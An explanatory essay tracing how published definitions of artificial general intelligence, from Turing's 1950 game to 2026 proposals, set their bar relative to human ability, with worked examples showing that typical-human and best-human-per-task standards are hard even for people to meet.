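# How definitions of artificial general intelligence rise beyond what people can do

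## What AGI means and why its bar is in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that is competent at many kinds of task rather than just one. Most people who use the term also define it by comparison with humans. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system at least as capable as humans at the great majority of cognitive tasks. That wording leaves open questions such as which humans and how large a majority, and writers answer them differently. The choice of definition matters outside research because several companies have made AGI their stated goal and some government strategies refer to it.

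By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no person had proved, but people still disagreed over whether AGI existed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that specialists objected when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, spoke in September of an "AGI era". Part of the disagreement is about what the systems can do, but much of it is about what a system must do to count as AGI. Some participants think the bar is now higher than most people, or any person, could reach.

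### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper in which Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. Gubrud meant machines that could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or copy the brain's design. Gubrud also doubted that such machines would stay at the human level for long, because a computer that reasoned as well as a person would not get tired, would have instant access to databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", Gubrud wrote. The blurring of human-level and superhuman machines, which many people now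 complain about, therefore dates back to the earliest known use of the term.

Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to powerful AI and needed a title. As Goertzel recounted in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), the working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, and a former employee, Shane Legg, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel heard about only some years later. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the phrase's revival slightly earlier, to 2001.

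Legg, Goertzel and their allies were reacting against *narrow AI*, systems built for one task or a small group of tasks. The best-known example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and lost sight of the field's original aim, a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term AGI as a pejorative used to divide researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She adds that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

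The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an older rival term, "strong AI", for roughly the same idea. Goertzel rejected it because it implied that existing systems were "weak", a poor description of a chess program as good as Deep Blue. He also objected that the philosopher John Searle had already given the term another meaning, concerning whether a machine really has a mind.

Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that one main goal of the new name had also been to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators to his own projects. A workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, where Goertzel realised how many AI researchers had kept quiet about their AGI ambitions for fear of harming their reputations. A yearly conference began in 2008.

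This history does not settle the present dispute for either side. AGI was contrasted with narrow AI in breadth, and Deep Blue counted as narrow even though it played chess well. But Goertzel described the book's subject as AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond", which puts the minimum at the human level, without saying which humans, and sets no maximum.

### Generality and level

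*Generality* is how many kinds of task a system can do, and *level* is how well it does them. In a paper for the 2010 AGI conference, Goertzel gave a formal definition that separated the generality of an intelligence from its degree. Morris and colleagues based their classification on the same distinction, calling the two "breadth" and "depth".

A pocket calculator and an early language model show how far a system's level of ability can differ from its generality. The calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person but can do nothing else, so its level is superhuman and its generality is close to zero. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but weak. They were barely articulate, yet they would attempt a poem, a translation, a recipe or a piece of code on request. Musser uses this pair of examples in *AI labs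 are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, to argue that public discussion has come to treat the two measures as one.

| Level | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Below a skilled adult | A simple rule-based program | The first large language models |
| About equal to a skilled adult | A filter that detects abusive comments | What many definitions mean by AGI |
| Above every human | A pocket calculator, at arithmetic | Superintelligence |

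*Superintelligence*, or ASI for artificial superintelligence, is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in practically all domains. It ranks at the top in both generality and level of skill. A chess engine that no grandmaster can beat is not a superintelligence, because it lacks generality. A machine that does everything about as well as an average office worker is not one either, because its skill is too low. The top level in the classification of Morris and colleagues is slightly easier to reach, since a system there has to outperform all humans but not by any particular margin. If AGI requires only breadth and human-level skill, any superintelligence would count as AGI, but an AGI need not be a superintelligence. The people who revived the term "AGI" kept the two ideas apart. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually and saw nothing special about that level, which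 Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

People dispute whether the definition of AGI should require any level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that generality is enough and that AGI therefore arrived with language models. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that a model has to learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word well, and that there is then no fixed list of things a user can ask of it. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that the definition also needs a measure of performance, because a model that can attempt mathematics or write code but is not reliably correct is not yet general in a useful sense. This seems right, since a program that attempted everything and succeeded at nothing would otherwise qualify. But it leaves open how much reliability to demand,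 which is the subject of most of the later argument.

The two measures are also less independent than the calculator example suggests. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level, so raising the target shrinks the range even if the system stays the same. In September 2023 they judged that the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the level of a median skilled adult, but did most other things at roughly the level of an unskilled person. The same models therefore appear twice in their table, as general systems at the lowest AI level, "Emerging AGI", and as narrow systems at the next level up. A critic who says that a model "isn't really general" may mean only that it does not perform well enough on enough tasks, which is a claim about level.

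Morris and colleagues sort systems into two categories of breadth, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that breadth comes in degrees, and their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has five levels of generality. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system's level depends on the number and variety of tasks it has mastered. On such a scale, whether a system is general no longer has a yes-or-no answer, and the threshold for AGI is more obviously a choice.

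### The complaint, and what a "shifted" definition can mean

People who think the bar has risen too far argue that AGI was supposed to mean a machine with the broad competence that people have. They object that critics now call a machine "not AGI" because it lacks abilities that most people, and sometimes all people, also lack. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" these days mean superintelligence, or are asking a different question, such as whether the machine is conscious or has a soul.

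Some serious researchers have made remarks that set the bar above human ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would be "learning much better than us and reasoning much better than us". No human meets that standard if it is taken literally. But Bach started from an ordinary human ability, since people learn to reason without reading the entire internet and current systems do not. The part of his objection about learning from little material compares current systems with people as they are, and only the rest goes beyond what people can do.

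The complaint does not apply to some verdicts of "not AGI." *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint that compares rival definitions, describes a proposal by thirty-three authors to test AI systems against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They found the systems strong in areas that depend heavily on knowledge but critically deficient at storing long-term memories, which nearly every adult does without trying. Whether the complaint holds for a given verdict depends on which ability the machine lacks and how many people have it.

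The word "general" adds to the dispute. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. Goertzel similarly conceded in 2011 that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general. A definition of AGI that required complete generality would therefore exclude people too.

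People who say the definition of AGI has shifted may mean any of three things: someone changed the written definition, speakers now use a different definition that already existed, or readers now interpret the same words more strictly.

Changes in the written definition are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare dated texts. At least one change lowered the bar in one respect, by dropping physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight, and Gubrud's machines were meant to work in mines and factories. According to Mitchell, the common definitions dropped the physical world once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Morris and colleagues likewise count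 physical skill as adding to a system's generality but don't require it.

Switching to a different definition can reverse the verdict on whether a machine is AGI, even if no definition is rewritten. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition and one sceptical position. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions that place a system in a scheme of capabilities, build on human psychological testing, or measure how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence of machines replacing workers, and the sceptical position rejects yes-or-no verdicts on AGI. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally deserves less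 weight than the fact that the answers differ. The definition can also change within a few paragraphs. METR's briefing begins with the common human-level meaning, then openly redefines AGI for the rest of the document as AI that automates most non-physical work "at an expert level", including months-long projects. Speakers in public arguments often make such changes without saying so.

A stricter reading of the same words is the hardest of these to notice. Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and Morris and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks and which people. Most adults cannot prove a theorem, interpret a chest X-ray or translate a contract from Korean, but some adults can do each one. One reader will leave all three out of the test because a typical person cannot do them, while another will include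 them because people do them every day, and will then expect a single machine to do all three, which hardly any single person could. Aguilera Briones identifies another gap, the conditions of access and effort. The result can depend on whether the human may look things up and how long each side gets.

Better evidence about the machines would narrow the disagreement but might not end it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, so even people who agree on a definition can struggle to tell whether a system meets it. Aguilera Briones doubts that measurement alone could settle the matter, because calling something intelligent partly describes it and partly rates it. People who agree about everything a machine does can still disagree about how much that is worth.

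AI companies now also have a commercial interest in lowering the bar for AGI. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies have lately been trying to erase it. Some of their announcements are too vague to show whether the definition has changed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined statements by the heads of two companies that AGI had arrived, or probably had, and found that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold.

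## What published definitions have asked for, 1950 to 2026

We can test whether the bar for AGI has risen by comparing definitions from different dates. For each one, it helps to ask whose ability the machine has to match, how many tasks count, and whether the machine must already do those tasks or only be able to learn them. The last distinction makes a large difference, because a capable adult could learn almost any one of a thousand ordinary jobs, but no adult can already do all of them.

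Several of the texts below predate the term AGI or deliberately avoid it. They belong here because later writers treat them as statements of the same goal. For instance, Morris and colleagues begin their review of nine definitions with Alan Turing.

### From an imitation game to every paid job

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The machine therefore only has to match a man at a single task, although the questions can range widely. Morris and colleagues think the test is too weak to define AGI, because modern language models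 pass some versions of it and because it often shows how easily people are fooled.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in David Chalmers, *The Singularity*). Good wanted a name for a machine that could design better machines than people can, so his definition had to require more than human ability.

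Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, sets two standards. The machines had to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", which compares them with one brain. They also had to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This second standard compares them with a whole workforce, because few people can both run a factory and plan a battle.

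The computer scientist Nils Nilsson made the workforce comparison explicit in 2005 with an "employment test", in a passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction they perform acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's sample of jobs included dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson (2008) put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs in a set of lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

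Nilsson expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult and answered in advance, "After all, humans do all of those things." No single human does all of them, so Nilsson was inferring what one human-level machine should do from what people can do collectively. He made this argument long before any machine was successful enough for sceptics to be suspected of raising the bar to exclude it. The test required only modest skill at each task, such as washing dishes acceptably, but a wider range of skills than any person has.

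Nilsson's plan for building such a machine was easier to satisfy than the test. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote the same 2005 article, which called for systems that "can learn and be taught" to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans can. Many young adults come close to that description, because they could train for most of those jobs, one at a time. Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's statement as their practical goal and planned a route to it that followed human development from birth to adulthood. They judged that the AI systems of the day lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old.

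Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter left humans out altogether. Their one-sentence definition, which appears in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), makes intelligence an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry the most weight. The formula gives every agent a score, including a person, but sets no pass mark, so anyone who uses it to define AGI must still choose a threshold. The score also depends on which reference computer runs the programs. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial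 General Intelligence?*, objects that the right choice of computer can make any software agent score as optimal.

Chalmers's 2010 paper named three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" meant human-level intelligence, "AI+" meant a system "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" (quoted in Shanahan 2012), and "AI++" meant systems much further ahead. With these terms, a person can say that AI has arrived but AI+ has not, a distinction that the single term AGI doesn't make.

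### Two definitions that changed

The clearest rise in a written definition was for "high-level machine intelligence" rather than AGI. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of dated quotations, includes definitions of the term from two surveys of AI researchers. In 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines that could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had chosen an unfamiliar term because they feared that existing ones, including AGI, would tie their questionnaire to particular groups or opinions.

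OpenAI's wording, by contrast, became less demanding. Its April 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI was a weakly defined term but generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". A system that matches people in many fields could fall well short of outperforming them at most valuable work. OpenAI did not withdraw the charter's definition, so both were in circulation at once.

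### Five levels instead of one threshold

Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 to replace the single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat beats an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (originally called "Virtuoso") the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

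The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The effect is large for rarer skills. If one adult in 500 can translate a contract from Korean, a system at the 50th percentile of those translators is ahead of 99.9 percent of all adults, because it beats half the translators and everyone who cannot do the job. On a task that nearly everyone can do, such as following a simple story, the two figures would be almost the same. How hard it is to reach Competent AGI therefore depends on how many specialist skills are on the list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues left that list for later work.

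Aguilera Briones credits the scheme with making it harder to quietly change the standard, because a critic has to say which level a system has failed to reach. But the scheme still needs to specify how percentiles translate into levels, and no procedure governs changes to the levels or the tests behind them.

Morris and colleagues also placed earlier definitions on their ladder. This is a small test of the claim that the bar keeps rising, and in date order the required level goes up once and then comes down. They put Legg's 2008 description at the Competent level, along with the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's from 2015, which asks for a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. They put OpenAI's 2018 charter higher, at Exceptional. Of two proposals from 2023, they put Mustafa Suleyman's "artificial capable intelligence" at Competent, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter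 Norvig's claim that language models were already AGI at Emerging.

These placements are rough. Legg co-wrote the paper, and the charter does not say which humans a machine has to outperform. Suleyman's proposal also looks out of place at the 50th percentile, since it asks an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, which few skilled adults could do.

### Whether the texts rise over time

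Definitions from 2025 differ from each other about as much as definitions from different decades do. Bennett would count a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. In October, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a well-educated adult as the standard and ruled out "a superhuman aggregate" of all such adults' knowledge. They divided the mind into ten abilities, including storing new long-term memories, so a system that cannot keep learning fails. In December, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) used "AGI" for systems that keep improving themselves without help across diverse tests, and likened this to "superintelligent" performance. A machine that meets the October definition might still fall one or more levels short of AGI under the December one.

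| Year | Definition | Whose ability is the mark | How many tasks | Do or learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | A man playing the same game | One: typed conversation | Do |
| 1965 | Good | Far above the cleverest human | All intellectual activities | Do |
| 1997 | Gubrud | The human brain | Nearly any industrial or military operation that needs intelligence | Both |
| 2005 | Nilsson | Acceptable work in each job | All ordinary jobs, scored as a fraction | Do in the test, learn in the plan |
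| 2007 | Legg and Hutter | Nobody | A wide range of environments | Achieve goals, which may take learning |
| 2010 | Chalmers | Human level (AI), above the most intelligent human (AI+), far above (AI++) | No list | Not specified |
| 2014 | Müller and Bostrom | A typical human | Most professions | Do |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | Better and cheaper than human workers | Every task | Do |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Better than humans, without saying which | Most economically valuable work | Do |
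| 2023 | Morris and colleagues, Competent level | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Both |
| 2025 | Altman | Human level | Many fields | Do |
| 2025 | Bennett | A human scientist | As broad as a scientist's range | Learn |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities | Both |
| 2025 | *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | Nobody: the system must improve itself | Several families of tests | Learn |

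Hendrycks and colleagues write that the criteria for AGI "continually shift" as machines master new tasks. The definitions in the table do shift, but they don't rise steadily. Good's 1965 standard is higher than almost every later one, and the 2025 standard of a well-educated adult covers a far narrower range than Nilsson's 1,500 jobs. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, already listed self-improvement as a goal for machines. Modest definitions still appear. In May 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* built on the percentile levels and kept human capabilities as a main reference point.

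Nilsson's test included the physical tasks that later definitions dropped. Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out because they want to measure the mind, not the body that carries out its decisions. Morris and colleagues note that physical abilities seem to lag behind the others. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) find no explanation for why the percentile levels omit physical tasks, since these look no harder to test than mental ones. They argue that valuing mental work over physical work is a moral and political choice.

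A table of texts cannot show how many people use each definition, so it would not reveal whether most people had switched their standard from a typical human to Good's machine. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a change could go unnoticed through an "illusion of consensus", in which people who share a term wrongly assume that they share a goal. The dated texts do show that definitions with higher and lower bars have been available for decades, so a speaker who wants either kind rarely has to invent one.

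### The argument between Marcus and Legg

In 2023 Legg and Gary Marcus, who had discussed the definition of AGI a year earlier, each suggested that the other side had changed it. Legg was a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the people who had named the field. Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, was a prominent critic of claims made for language models. The exchange took place by early October.

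Legg wrote on the social network X that by AGI he meant a machine that does better than a typical person on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do", and that such a machine was not too far off. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", which he thought only showed how much progress there had been.

Marcus replied the next day. In part of his reply, he accepted Legg's standard for the sake of argument but denied that machines were close to meeting it. Typical people can cope with strange situations on the road, answer questions about a film they have just seen, and learn the rules of chess from a short explanation. In his view, the systems of 2023 could do none of these reliably. High scores on standard tests did not impress him, because the answers might have been in a system's training data.

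Marcus also thought the standard was wrong, and compared it to lowering a basketball rim "from 10 feet to 7". People are bad at long multiplication, he wrote, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. An AGI should likewise do what users ask or admit that it cannot. He answered the charge of moving the bar with "Whose goal post changed? Not mine." In 2022 he had defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He had offered Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, which Morris and colleagues list: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning a mathematical proof written in ordinary language into symbols. By his own count, ordinary untrained people could do three of the five. Marcus says in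 *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that he consulted Legg and Ben Goertzel when he drew up the criteria.

Marcus has a good case that he did not raise his criteria in 2023 to keep out a machine that had met them, because they were already beyond most people in 2022. But this also supports much of Legg's point, since most humans would fail two of the five tasks. The calculator comparison also sets a higher standard than the 2022 wording. A machine whose reliability was "comparable to" a person's would get long multiplication wrong fairly often, which Marcus would not accept in 2023.

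Marcus's claim that Legg had lowered the bar is harder to establish. The older description that Morris and colleagues credit to Legg and Goertzel, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, sets no level of performance. Legg's post set one that was lower than what Marcus had in mind, but not necessarily lower than what Legg had meant before. Within weeks, Legg also put his name to the percentile levels, where Competent AGI has to match the median of skilled adults on most tasks. The standard in his post required less skill, but on more tasks. If a founder of the field could publish two such different standards in one season, the term had no exact meaning for either man to change.

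Marcus later co-wrote an easier standard with Hendrycks and thirty-one others. Their definition leaves out the kitchen task and requires the skills of an educated adult, where the Musk bet required a flawless programmer. A paper with that many authors is bound to be a compromise, so it may not state his own view. In his introduction to *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, Marcus says that real-world flexibility has historically been central to what AGI means. Nilsson's educable systems and Shanahan's definition support this, but Turing's game and OpenAI's charter do not mention flexibility.

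Marcus feared that an easier definition would let technology companies "prematurely declare victory". *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that a new definition can mislead the public whatever anyone's motives are. Most people never hear about a new technical definition, so when the news reports that a machine has met it, they assume the old meaning and believe that far more has happened than actually has.

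### A vague target seen from a distance

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offered another explanation in June 2026. A vague definition seems precise when machines are far from meeting it. As they get closer, people discover they had been picturing different things, so they disagree more even if nobody has changed their definition.

Suppose three people each chose a standard for AGI in 2010 and never changed it. The first requires fluent typed conversation, the second requires the abilities of a typical adult, and the third requires the ability to do every job on Nilsson's list. In 2010 they appear to agree, because they all say that no machine is AGI. Once a machine converses fluently, the first person says that AGI has arrived and the other two say that it has not. To the first person, the others seem to have raised their standards.

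*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post from January 2025, had made a similar point with an example from travel. "Let's go to New York!" is a clear enough suggestion in another city, but it means nothing to somebody already standing in Times Square. The post treated widespread disagreement as a sign that AGI was close. One reader objected in a comment that people also disagree heavily about what the second coming will look like. The objection is sound, because being near a vague target can cause disagreement, but so can a target that is confused or does not exist. It doesn't affect Irving's explanation, because he uses the machines' progress to explain the disagreement rather than inferring progress from disagreement.

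If people's standards are fixed, their new statements should match their old ones, and as machines improve, some people should say they qualify as AGI while others say they don't. If people are raising their standards to prevent machines from qualifying, the same person should accept a criterion and then ask for more after a machine meets it.

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared AGI already present, while Marcus thought it nowhere near. Statements by the same person at different dates are scarcer, and they show no consistent direction. Altman's wording became easier to satisfy between the charter and 2025. Marcus defended his 2022 criteria a year later and then signed an easier definition. Joscha Bach may have come to favour a more demanding one. In 2012 he wrote an article with Adams and colleagues whose stated goal was the range of intelligence found in humans, and in 2026 he asked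 for more in remarks to George Musser. This is weak evidence of a change, because the 2012 article allowed that full AGI might exceed human performance. The meaning of high-level machine intelligence also jumped between the 2014 and 2016 surveys, but different researchers wrote them, so the jump does not show that anyone changed their mind.

Old wording often can't show whether the bar has moved, because someone who said "human-level" in 2015 may never have considered which humans. A more informative test would show the same people the same descriptions of imaginary machines every year, such as one that can do any office job but forgets each day's events overnight, and ask whether each would be AGI. If their answers became stricter, the bar would have moved. Irving would be right if the answers held steady while arguments about actual machines grew. Writing criteria down before any machine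 can meet them also helps. Marcus did this with his five tasks, and the forecasting site Metaculus posted them, so others can check whether he accepts the result.

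## Which human the machine is compared with

Writing a criterion down in advance does not help much if it doesn't specify which human the machine has to match. People often describe AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do. As with Nilsson's list of jobs, no single person can do everything that people can do between them, so the description is more demanding than its mention of only human abilities suggests.

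### Two standards and three people

Let s_i(t) be the skill of person i at task t, and m(t) the skill of the machine at the same task.

- The *typical-human standard* requires m(t) ≥ median over i of s_i(t), for every task t.
- The *best-human-per-task standard* requires m(t) ≥ maximum over i of s_i(t), for every task t.

Suppose the whole human race consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and there are only three tasks.

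| | Translation | Bookkeeping | Chess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 85 | 45 | 60 |
| Chloe | 45 | 50 | 95 | 63 |
| Best score on each task | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Median score on each task | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Nobody in the table meets the best-human-per-task standard, which combines the top scores of three specialists (second-to-last row). Each person holds one of the three records and falls at least 35 points short of the other two.

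More surprisingly, nobody meets the typical-human standard either. Ana fails it on bookkeeping, Ben on chess and Chloe on translation. The median row is a composite too, because a different person has the middle score on each task.

The two standards are out of reach for different reasons. A machine that scored 50 in every subject would pass the typical-human standard, even though its average would be lower than that of any of the three people. It would be unusual only in having no weak subject. To pass the best-human-per-task standard, a machine would need an average of 90, while the best person averages 63. It would need much more skill overall as well as no weak subject.

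### What happens with more tasks

Adding tasks makes the typical-human standard harder for people to meet. By definition, half of all people are above the median on any one task. If skill at one task were unrelated to skill at another, a quarter of people would be above the median on both, an eighth on all of three tasks, and one in 1,048,576 (2^20) on all of twenty, or about 7,600 of the world's eight billion people.

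People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so skills are not independent. If skills follow a joint normal distribution and every pair correlates at 0.5, the share of people above the median on all n tasks is exactly 1/(n+1). For twenty tasks, that is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

The proof models a person's skill at task i as X_i = (Z_0 + Z_i)/√2, where Z_0 is a general ability that helps with every task, Z_i is an ability specific to task i, and all the Zs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Each X_i has a median of zero, and any two of them correlate at 0.5 because they share half their variance. The person is above the median at task i when Z_i is greater than −Z_0, so they are above the median at every task when −Z_0 is smaller than all of Z_1 to Z_n. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical about zero, −Z_0 is another independent draw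 from the same distribution. Each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that the person is above the median at every task is 1/(n+1).

The same reasoning gives the chance that −Z_0 takes any other rank, so under this model a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of tasks from 0 to 20. That makes it easy to compare "all" with looser wordings.

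| Above the median on | Share of people if skills are independent | Share if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 11 of 20 tasks ("most") | 41% | 48% |
| At least 18 of 20 tasks ("nearly all") | 0.02% | 14% |
| All 20 tasks | 0.0001% | 4.8% |

The correlation of 0.5 has not been measured for human skills in general. It is probably lower for skills that depend on years of separate training, such as surgery and contract law. But the conclusion holds even if the correlation is very different. With a correlation of 0.8, which would be very high for different jobs, about 18 percent of people would be above the median on all twenty tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 and the 1,500 or so jobs on Nilsson's list, about one person in 1,500 would be above the median on all of them.

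The US Air Force faced a physical version of this problem in 1952. Lieutenant Gilbert Daniels warned colleagues who were designing for the "average man" that it was "virtually impossible" to find one in the Air Force, because men's bodily dimensions vary so much. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, recount that none of the 4,063 personnel whose measurements Daniels had was average on all ten of the common dimensions he examined. Being average is harder than being above the median, since a man can miss it by being too tall as well as too short, but the designers made the same mistake of assuming that the middle values of separate measurements together described a real person.

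This arithmetic affects at least one current proposal for measuring AI, Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The framework sorts mental abilities into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and would place a system on the range of human scores for each. It says that a system above the median on all ten can match "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the faculties correlate at 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty equals or beats only one person in eleven on all ten. Another one in eleven beats the system on all ten, and everyone else is better than it at some things and worse at others. At that correlation, a system would need to be at about the 86th percentile on each faculty to match half the sample on all ten at once.

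The framework also describes a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Under the same assumption, about one person in 100,000 would reach that level. A footnote mentions a stronger test, the highest score in the sample on every faculty, with the caveat that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also depends on how many people take the test. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 people will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. A researcher who applies the best-human-per-task standard can therefore make it harder to meet by recruiting more volunteers.

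People as a group do much better than the average person on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, but the average person scored 60 percent. The claim that "humans can solve all of it" therefore describes the group. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent when the post appeared, far below both the group and the average person. A machine that scored 80 percent would do much better than the average person but worse than the group.

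### Outperforming humans at most valuable work

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether any person does this depends on who the "humans" are. The words "economically valuable" suggest a comparison with the people whom employers pay to do each job. No individual outperforms them at most jobs, because hardly anyone has professional skill in more than a few. If the "humans" are instead adults picked at random, with no training in the job, the table above suggests that nearly half of all people outperform them at most tasks. That would be a very low standard for AGI, because a machine could beat random adults at surgery, contract drafting and air traffic control and still be so bad at all three that nobody would hire it.

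Whether a quick learner could pick up more than half of all jobs with a few weeks of training depends on how one counts them. Suppose that in an economy of 100 workers, 60 do three jobs that are easy to learn, and the other 40 work in twenty specialist occupations at three times the pay. Someone who masters the three easy jobs can do the work of 60 percent of the workers, but those jobs make up only 3 of the 23 occupations, or 13 percent, and a third of all wages. In the charter, "most" could refer to workers, occupations or money, although "economically valuable" fits money best. Also, a newcomer who can do a job acceptably is not yet outperforming the people who do it every day.

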